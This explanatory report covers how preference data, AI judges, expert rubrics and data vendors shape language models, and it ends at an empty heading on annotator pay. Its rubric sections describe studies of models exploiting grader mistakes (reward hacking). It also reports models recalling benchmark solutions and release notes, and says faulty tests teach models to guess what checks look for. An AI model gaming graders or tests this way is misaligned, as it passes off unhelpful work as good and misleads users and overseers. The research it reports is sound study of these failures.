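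Suppose annotators choose the answer that agrees with a user's false belief 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers then receive about 0.2 more reward. If the original model agrees in 30% of its answers, training raises this to 34% with β = 1, 54% with β = 5, and 76% with β = 10. If annotators preferred corrections instead, the same process would reduce sycophancy.

Whether annotators favour answers that agree with the user depends on the dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with the user in three human preference datasets.

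| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But when users made false or unfounded claims about morals and relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The paper concludes that a general human taste for flattery is too simple an explanation. It also found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models, without any further training.

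Annotators' own explanations reveal little about whether flattery influenced their judgements. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 1.4% of written justifications mentioned agreement with the user or similar factors. Nvidia takes this as a sign that its guidelines worked, but annotators may not notice or admit such influence.

### Tracing favoured words

Chatbots overuse certain words, most famously "delve". To see whether human feedback might be responsible, Juzek and Ward had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, one only pretrained and the other also post-trained, continue 9,853 scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained version's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained version's, while "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Post-training involves more than human feedback, so this comparison can't isolate the feedback's effect.

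Juzek and Ward then asked people, most of them in Africa, to choose between two versions of an abstract, one with more of these words than the other. They recruited there because AI companies often hire annotators in poorer countries. Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time, which could easily be chance. Juzek and Ward call the result highly significant, but their test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their other analysis, which allows for differences between people and pairs, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

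Participants were also less likely to choose the wordier version when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that people tended to reject abstracts containing "delve", perhaps because they had learned to associate it with chatbots. Human feedback remains a plausible source of these words, but the experiments don't establish that it is one.

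### Annotators who submit chatbot text

Some people hired for their own judgement use a chatbot to do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The rate may be lower for other work, because this task was tedious and a chatbot could do it easily.

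The more recent *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers had noticed chatbot text. The figure was 60% among those with over five years' experience, which suggests that others had missed it. The paper also cites a finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for research studies, admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions.

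Chatbot text is hard to detect reliably. The researchers who had noticed it relied mostly on its style and on unusually fast completion, and only five had used automated detectors. Detectors are much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text or mixes it with their own. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a classifier flagged 55% of summaries from Prolific workers who had copied text and 9% from those who hadn't. The 9% could be false alarms or chatbot text that workers had retyped. Rejecting work on this evidence risks punishing honest workers.

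Comparisons are even harder to police, because a score of −2 looks the same whoever chose it. The only clues are the timing and the short written explanation, so bans like Nvidia's depend partly on trust. None of these studies measured spam at the vendors that supply AI developers. Those vendors' entry tests and reviewers may catch more of it.

### AI feedback in place of human comparisons

Developers also deliberately replace human judges with language models. An early example was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022 to reduce the need for human judgements of harm. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and trains on the rewritten answers. It then produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the better one in each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that these choices replace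 human comparisons in training.

The main attraction of AI preferences is that they cost less than human ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price of a human preference at $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and that of an AI preference at less than one cent. At those prices, three human judgements for each of Nvidia's 40,476 comparisons would cost at least $120,000, while one AI judgement for each would cost at most about $400.

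AI judges often agree with people about as much as people agree with one another. In *TaP* (2025), which compared judgements of 300 samples, human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. People and models also agreed close to 80% of the time, with one pairing reaching 90%. Models agreed with other models more than 90% of the time, but this doesn't show that they were accurate, because models can share the same mistakes. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. For example, when Bharadwaj and colleagues compared flattering answers with neutral ones, AI judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

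How well AI labels work for training, compared with human ones, depends on the task. *RLTHF* (2025) trained models on labels from GPT-4o or from people and measured how often the models' answers won comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the win rates were 59.2% with AI labels and 60.2% with human ones. For conversations about helpfulness and harm, they were 49.2% and 55.7%. The best results came from using AI labels for most comparisons and asking people to correct those the AI had probably got wrong. This beat using human labels throughout, though people labelled only 6% to 7% of the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly found that AI labelling with human guidance matched trusted labels better than either people or AI alone.

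Developers have therefore moved much of their routine comparison work to models, but still pay people for harder judgements. In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, despite having the strongest models. They knew of no evidence on how well a model can replace a specialist in judging answers in the specialist's own field.

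## What domain experts produce

AI developers hire doctors, lawyers, engineers and other domain experts to make data that general annotators can't. These experts mainly produce hard questions with known answers, rubrics for grading open-ended work, and simulated workplaces in which models practise whole tasks.

### Why developers hire professionals

Early annotation needed little expertise. In Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on AI data companies, a vice-president of the data vendor Mercor recalls annotators sorting spam and marking stop signs in photographs. Later, they compared chatbot answers. As models improved, most people could no longer tell which of two answers about chemistry or tax law was right, so vendors recruited people with doctorates and mathematics olympiad medals to write solutions and grading criteria.

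Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers, and most professional work can't be scored automatically. A program can run code against tests, but it can't judge whether a contract protects a client. Public web pages are no substitute for expert judgment, because they rarely record why a lawyer changed one clause and left another. Expert criteria can help even where a program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a verdict on the final answer gives no information about the reasoning behind it.

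Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of how much work lacks a public test. Mercor matched 29 benchmarks to a US government list of 923 occupations and found that they covered tasks in 208. It estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor sells expert data, so it benefits from pointing out gaps, and it acknowledges that a list of only 29 benchmarks understates coverage.

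### Questions with known answers

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data vendor Scale AI, is the best-known collection of expert questions. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions contributed its 2,500 questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Developers can train models on questions in the same format.

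Many of the experts' answers are wrong. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published research contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 points), and that the exam's organisers later found an error rate of 18% in their own check. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found incorrect or unphysical reference answers to 16 of 99 questions.

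Hurried review is one cause of the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The organisers probably made the problem worse by accepting only questions that leading models failed, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and models solve 80% of the others. Out of every 100 submissions, this filter keeps all five faulty questions and only 19 sound ones, so about 21% of the finished exam is faulty.

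*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit after the exam's release, rewards for people who reported errors, and the removal of questions that a web search could answer. In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions, approved 668 as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The reviewers also corrected smaller faults, such as missing assumptions, and set aside questions they couldn't settle, so these figures don't mean that nearly three-quarters of the questions had wrong answers.

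Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Some of this gain could be artificial. The reviewers consulted answers from leading models when they looked for errors, which may have made them more likely to notice errors where models disagreed with the reference answer. But experts made the final decisions.

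### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs, had similar problems despite much more careful screening. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

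OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%).** These demanded a particular implementation. One test tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair with a different function name failed.
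- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%).** These checked for work that the task didn't ask for. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them, and a faulty test makes failure more likely. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

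GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on the software's later release notes. Faulty tests can do more damage in training than in a benchmark because they teach a model to guess what the test checks for instead of doing what the user asked.

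### From rubric to reward

For work without a single right answer, an expert can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task. An LLM grader then decides which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for turning these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1. Desirable features have positive weights w and mistakes have negative ones:

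R = (sum of w for desirable features present + sum of |w| for mistakes avoided) / (sum of |w| for all criteria)

Suppose a user writes that their dog has just eaten raw bread dough, which is an emergency. A short answer tells the owner to phone a vet now, because the dough is swelling and its yeast is producing alcohol. A longer answer explains the same danger, lists warning signs and suggests contacting a vet in the morning if any appear. A vet has written four criteria:

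| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the owner to phone a vet immediately | +4 | Yes | No |
| Explains that dough swells and yeast produces alcohol | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs | +2 | No | Yes |
| Tells the owner to make the dog vomit without asking a vet | −3 | No | No |

The short answer earns 5 points (4 + 1) for what it includes and 3 for the mistake it avoids, so its reward is 8/10, or 0.8. The long answer earns 6 points (1 + 2 + 3), so its reward is 0.6.

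Suppose the vet had worded the top criterion as "mentions contacting a vet". The long answer would meet every criterion and earn 1.0, while the short one would stay at 0.8. If these were the only two answers in a group, GRPO would give the short answer an advantage of +1 and the long one −1 with the original wording. The careless wording would swap these advantages, so training would push the model towards advice that could kill the dog.

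HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics with about 48,000 criteria in total to grade answers in 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, to write criteria for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The benchmark also has 34 criteria that recur across conversations, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to a doctor. For these, OpenAI checked that a majority of the physicians reviewing a conversation agreed that the criterion applied.

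### What rubrics add to training

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rubrics as a training signal at Scale AI. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o mini graded the model's attempts. The best method showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single overall score. It produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, over scoring answers without a rubric.

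In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians' rubrics with other kinds of supervision. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, overall rating | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
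| Reinforcement learning, model-written rubrics without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, model-written rubrics with reference answers | 35.9% |

Expert judgement was more useful here as a grading standard than as text to imitate. But physicians' rubrics did no better than those a language model wrote from a good reference answer. A developer might therefore pay an expert to write one good answer per question and have a model write the rubric.

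Model-written rubrics can also contain mistakes that an expert would probably catch. One science question in the dataset is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word appears to be a garbled form of "emulsifiers", yet the rubric gives four points for explaining what immulcifiers do. A model that pointed out the error could lose those points.

The gain on HealthBench may also be inflated, because GPT-4o mini graded both the training answers and the test answers. A model that learned to exploit this grader's mistakes would also score well on the test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy in this respect, because its multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

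### How models exploit rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, found that models do exploit GPT-4o mini's grading, the same over-optimisation that affects reward models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o mini as the grader and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with this panel on 83% of medical criteria. Among criteria for which the model had newly gained credit since the previous check, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65%.

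With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine. The two graders made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Experts can prevent some of these mistakes by splitting criteria that require several things, such as the vet's criterion about swelling and alcohol.

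A more accurate grader can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. After a model went through medical training with the stronger grader, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

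The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, that second share was higher, but still only 22.5%. An expert can list facts that an answer should contain, but not every way it could mislead. The first set of rubrics came from a dataset that language models had generated. The judges were also language models, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

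Researchers are looking for ways to detect this exploitation early:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades answers every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks how many criteria only the original grader accepts.
- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader so that they can see when a model starts to exploit them.
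- Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable it finds them without it. When this gap stops shrinking, the model has stopped absorbing what the rubric asks for. The measure followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and needs no second grader.

### Tasks from real jobs

Experts also supply whole pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as lawyers, nurses and film editors. The contributors averaged 14 years' experience and passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each based tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. One task is to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and loudspeaker labelled.

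The average task would take a professional seven hours. Other people reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average. To test a model, experts in the same occupation compare its work with the human version without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour, but two graders agree only 71% of the time.

At GDPval's release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 later reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers newer models, but compares them with one another instead of with people. Its three highest-rated models, Claude Opus 5.5 (1866), Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856), are effectively tied because the margins of error are about 26 points.

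GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and all the necessary files, and the model gets one attempt. In a real job, people often have to work out what the task is, ask colleagues and respond when plans change, so these scores don't show that a model could do 85% of a professional's job.

### Simulated workplaces

Simulated workplaces are meant to teach and test those skills. According to Huxiu, a vendor supplies a task, an environment in which the model can act, and a verifier that scores the result. In one example, a manager asks for a trip to be arranged to see someone in Shanghai next week and gives no other details. The model has to search emails to find out who the manager means, check the calendar for conflicts and make a booking. The vendor therefore builds a working mailbox, calendar and booking system. Each must respond realistically to the model's actions and reset before the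 next attempt.

Vendors sometimes buy the records of failed companies to fill these systems. One Chinese vendor, Humanlaya, looks for businesses that had about 100 employees at their peak. Old emails show what employees did but not why, so experts still have to explain what good work would look like. Their rubrics can have 40 or 50 criteria for one task, and some have more than 100.

Some of these workplaces are much harder for models than GDPval. *DAYJOB*, from another data vendor, Surge AI, includes 50 tax assignments spread over 1,789 files. The model must notice problems the client has missed, and the best model on these assignments, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 leads in healthcare with 48.3% and in finance with 42.5%. In CoreCraft, Surge AI's simulated start-up company, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.4%.

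The low score in tax partly reflects a strict standard, since an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the rubric's points. This suits tax returns, where one error can be costly, but it makes the pass rate a poor guide to how useful the failed attempts were. Artificial Analysis says that a legal benchmark it runs with the company Harvey gives no credit to work that contains a serious invented fact, even if the work meets every criterion. This rule guards against the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues found in rubrics.

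### How much expert data adds to ability

Small sets of well-chosen examples can change a model's behaviour considerably. In 2023, researchers from Meta and several universities fine-tuned LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, on only 1,000 prompts and answers. People rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches them how to present it.

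Two projects in 2025, s1 and LIMO, obtained similar results for mathematical reasoning. Both trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, which DeepSeek also used in experiments with much more training. The table shows scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Training of Qwen2.5 32B | Score |
|---|---|
| s1: 1,000 worked solutions | 56.7% |
| LIMO: 817 worked solutions | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek: 800,000 examples from rejection sampling and other sources | 72.6% |
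| DeepSeek: large-scale reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |

Training on the small sets worked better than reinforcement learning on a model of the same size, but the sets depended on reinforcement learning done elsewhere. Google's Gemini wrote the solutions for s1, and other strong reasoning models supplied most of LIMO's. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its much larger base model, the AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked solutions. The s1 and LIMO results therefore show the value of choosing examples well, but not of having experts write them.

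Sceptics object that such training only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, because a thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research in which models improved substantially even when the rewards were spurious. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that base models, given enough attempts, solved at least as many problems as the same models after reinforcement learning.

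The objection probably applies to much of the gain from small sets, but that gain still matters because a user usually wants one good answer, not hundreds of answers with a correct one somewhere among them. The pattern also doesn't always hold. In the *AuXSpec* experiments, extra attempts didn't make up for the lack of reinforcement learning.

A rubric can only reward something that the model already writes at least sometimes, because GRPO trains the model on differences between its own answers. To teach a fact or method that is missing from the pretraining text, an expert has to supply it in a worked answer or in documents that the model can read during the task.

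There is little public evidence on what expert tasks add to the largest models. The closest comes from Moonshot, which removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This weakened the model's hacking ability but left most of it intact. One model-training team told Huxiu that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples could make a model fairly capable in a specialised field. Huxiu also reports that developers now run ablations on the data they buy and drop suppliers whose data is disorganised, but they keep the ablation results private.

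## The companies that supply annotators

Data vendors recruit and pay most of the people who write rubrics, compare answers or build practice tasks, then sell the finished data to AI developers. The largest vendors have revenues of around a billion dollars a year. Many of their annotators never learn which model they helped to train.

### From developer to annotator

Suppose a developer finds that its model gives poor advice about sick animals, and wants 2,000 tasks with rubrics written by vets. It sends a vendor a specification covering the cases to include, the rubric format, the writers' qualifications and the standard for accepting their work. The vendor gives the project a code name, recruits the vets and pays them. Other annotators check the vets' work. On some Mercor projects, writers create each task and reviewers approve it, return it for changes or discard it, according to *揭秘Mercor*,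 a Chinese profile of the company (周, 2026).

A vendor may use other vendors. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, directly hired some of the people who rated Google's AI answers and found others through subcontractors. Mercor also started in AI training as a subcontractor. 周 reports that it recruited more than 1,000 engineers to work for leading developers through Scale AI. It began selling directly to developers after some of the engineers complained about payment and management.

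Each extra company takes a share of the money and adds a step between the person who wrote the specification and the person who applies it. A vet who finds an instruction confusing has to ask a project lead at the vendor, who may have to ask the developer.

Annotators learn very little about the client. Mercor's job listing *Social Media Writers/Bloggers/Written Content Creators* describes the client only as "a major AI research group". Mercor forbids contractors to discuss its clients online or to suggest in their employment history that they worked for one. This secrecy protects developers, because a batch of tasks can reveal where a model is weak and what its developer plans to improve. But it also prevents annotators from refusing work for a particular company or judging what their work might be used for.

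### Offices, platforms and marketplaces

Outsourcing firms such as GlobalLogic and Sama organise annotators into managed teams. Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco and offices in Kenya, where its staff labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. Managers in an office can supervise annotators closely and control access to sensitive material, but building a team for each new subject takes time.

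Open task platforms admit far more people. On Outlier, which Scale AI runs, people sign up online, pass tests to qualify for projects and take tasks when they are available. Scale can therefore expand or shrink a project quickly, but annotators cannot count on work from one week to the next.

Expert marketplaces choose people for their professional knowledge. Several began as recruitment businesses and already had ways to find and screen candidates. Mercor used to place Indian software engineers with American start-ups. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, reports that Turing did similar work until OpenAI asked it to help train models to write code. Handshake, a careers network for students, entered the market in 2025. The table shows Contrary Research's figures for some of Mercor's competitors.

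| Company | People it can draw on | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | About 1 million annotators | $1.2 billion in 2024 |
| Scale AI | Not given | $870 million in 2024 |
| Turing | Over 3 million software developers | About $300 million, annualised |
| micro1 | Not given | Over $100 million, annualised, in December 2025 |
| Handshake | 18 million students and alumni | Not given |

Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it exceeds actual yearly revenue at a growing company. The networks that companies claim are also much larger than their active workforces. Mercor claimed a network of nearly five million experts in 2026, but 周 reports that just over 30,000 contractors were active each week in May, or about 0.6% of the network.

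### Interviews, offers and pauses

Mercor once advertised for lawyers to translate Chinese legal material and check its terminology, on a project it expected to last two months. Applicants needed an advanced law degree, native-level Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China. They had to complete two interviews with an AI system and then a paid trial.

The AI interviewer asks questions about the role for roughly 20 minutes, then transcribes and evaluates the answers. Mercor calls this its "standard and only method for screening candidates", and reuses the result whenever another job requires the same interview. Candidates can retake an interview up to three times, but hiring managers can see how many times they have. Mercor says the system keeps its standards consistent, but someone who talks fluently about medicine for 20 minutes may write poor rubrics, which is a good reason to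 add a paid trial.

Mercor also uses software to help decide who gets work. The software scores how well candidates' experience, skills and interview results match the needs of each project. Mercor can then offer the best matches jobs they never applied for. New contractors go through identity and background checks, which typically take one or two weeks, before they can start.

The client's needs determine how long the work lasts. When a project pauses, Mercor sets every contractor's weekly limit to zero hours but keeps them in the project's pool. Pauses have no set maximum length, and individual contractors can't ask for a project to resume. When a project ends, contractors have to apply for another one.

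Musen, a Mercor project on Meta's short videos, shows how suddenly annotation work can end. It involved about 5,000 people at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. One of them told Business Insider that managers had stressed how happy the client was and had said the project would run until the end of 2025. Mercor ended it in November and invited contractors to join a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, later said its recruitment materials had described Musen as temporary.

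Developers value this flexibility because it lets them add thousands of people for a few months without employing them. The contractors bear much of the cost, since they are unpaid between projects and during pauses.

### Where $100 of spending goes

Mercor's finances are unusually well documented because journalists obtained documents it had prepared for investors. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from developers of foundation models. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

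Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, including the money that Mercor passes on. About two thirds goes to contractors, as 周 reports, so $100 of a developer's spending is divided roughly as follows:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contractors, before tax and their own expenses | $67 |
| Mercor, to cover its other costs and any profit | $33 |

Mercor's weekly payments support this estimate. The company said in May 2026 that it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week, which would come to more than $364 million over six months. Two thirds of $614 million is $409 million, which is plausible because Mercor's payments were rising.

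The contractors' share may have fallen. Contrary Research reports that Mercor's markup was about 35% in early 2024. If that means Mercor added 35% to what it paid contractors, they received about $74 of every $100 that customers paid. Subcontracting can reduce the share much further. If a developer's money passed through two companies that each kept a third, about $44 of every $100 would reach the annotator.

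Mercor's $33 pays for recruiters, project managers, software and the AI models it runs. Foody (2026) says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Mercor also pays people who recruit a new contractor 20% of that contractor's earnings, up to a cap. If this money comes from Mercor's own share, it takes about $13 of the $33 until the payments reach the cap.

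In November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Foody had said annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. The valuation is about ten times that June figure, but about 30 times the part that Mercor keeps after paying contractors. Sacra, an investment research company, estimates that annualised revenue reached $3 billion by the end of October.

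Investors are also betting that a few large customers will stay. The Information notes that Mercor would be vulnerable if OpenAI, Anthropic or another big developer switched to a rival.

### Why Scale AI's customers left

In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale then lost several large customers that compete with Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale. Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to pull back.

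The main concern was that Meta might learn what its rivals were working on. A vendor sees the tasks a developer wants, the answers the developer considers good and often the mistakes its current model makes. This information can show, months before a new model's release, which abilities the developer plans to improve.

Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that the company remained independent and would still protect customers' data. ForkLog reports that Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. But Wang kept his seat on Scale's board while working for Meta, and customers that could use other vendors had little reason to take the risk.

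Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024 and planned to spend $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters figures that Storyboard18 cites. The 2024 amount was about 17% of Scale's revenue. Ownership doesn't explain every departure. Fortune reported that OpenAI had decided several months before the deal to reduce its business with Scale.

Surge AI, Mercor and other vendors gained customers as a result. Musen shows that Meta also continued to buy from Scale's competitors, but Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that it stopped working with Mercor after a data breach there in March 2026. Nvidia, which trains the Nemotron models and is an important Mercor customer, is now also a Mercor shareholder, having taken part in the November funding round.

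### New vendors in China

Similar conflicts could arise in China. Huxiu describes September 2026 reports that UniPat, a data vendor less than a year old, was seeking about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba would reportedly lead the investment and Tencent would join. Both companies develop their own models, so other developers might hesitate to show UniPat their plans. UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, previously worked on training Alibaba's Qwen models.

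Other new vendors specialise in different parts of the work. Copula Lab, whose founders came from the model developer MiniMax, builds long financial tasks in Chinese. Zhineng Zhishi (智能知识) has one system for finding experts and another for assigning and checking their work. Humanlaya builds simulated workplaces.

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all increased their purchases of outside data in 2026, according to Huxiu. DeepSeek has staff whose job is to buy data, while Moonshot's Kimi team buys little. A record of how someone used an application can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan.

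Vendors can seldom sell the same kind of material to a customer twice. A developer that buys 100,000 examples may turn them into 300,000 by varying their form, so it has little use for more like them. A vendor that has covered one branch of law, for instance, then has to find experts in another. Vendors can sell some datasets to several customers, which spreads the cost, but make others for a single developer.

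Chinese developers are also becoming potential customers for American vendors. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win their business, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### Specialists and automation

In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 of the roughly 1,500 people on its data annotation team, according to press reports. Most were general annotators, whom xAI called AI tutors. The company said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine. Unlike most of the workers described above, xAI's annotators worked for the developer itself, so the change reflected what xAI wanted from annotators rather than a switch between vendors.

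Automation helps explain this preference. AI judges now make many routine comparisons, while experts design tasks and grading criteria that a program can reuse. For APEX-SWE, a coding benchmark that Mercor made with the AI company Cognition, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs for each fault-finding task and hid 10 to 20 lines showing symptoms of the fault among them. They also prepared chat records, monitoring tools and a reference repair.

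Once such a task exists, a model can attempt it thousands of times without anyone grading the attempts by hand. Mercor told TIME that AI grading agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time on its APEX benchmark. The amount of human work then depends much more on how many new tasks a developer needs than on how many answers its models produce.

So far, spending on human work appears to be growing, although some of the growth at Mercor and its competitors is business that Scale lost. It is less clear whether the number of annotators is growing. Mercor reported more than 30,000 active contractors in both October 2025 and May 2026, while its payments to them rose by about a third, from at least $1.5 million a day to at least $14 million a week. Mercor therefore appears to be paying for more hours or more expensive work rather than many more people, although these figures are rounded minimums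 and it may not have counted active contractors the same way each time.

General annotation also continues. Musen employed thousands of people on fairly low-paid work two months after xAI's layoffs. The shift in demand towards specialists is therefore clearer than any overall fall in demand. General annotators are more likely than specialists to lose work to AI judges.

Mercor expects the shift to continue. 周 reports that the company told investors its revenue could approach $69 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 56%. That would leave at most $44 of every $100 in revenue for contractors, but their total pay could still reach about $30 billion a year. Mercor was trying to raise money when it made the forecast, which assumes that large businesses outside the AI industry will provide 57% of revenue. In early 2026, foundation model developers provided 91%.

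## Pay and working conditions of annotators

A vendor's total payments do not show what one annotator earns per hour. Experts earn much more per hour than general annotators, but both groups do unpaid work, lose projects at short notice and must keep their work secret.

Most of the evidence comes from people who volunteered to talk to unions, researchers or journalists, and people with complaints are probably more likely to volunteer. Their accounts are good evidence that a practice exists but weaker evidence of how common it is.

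### Pay per hour

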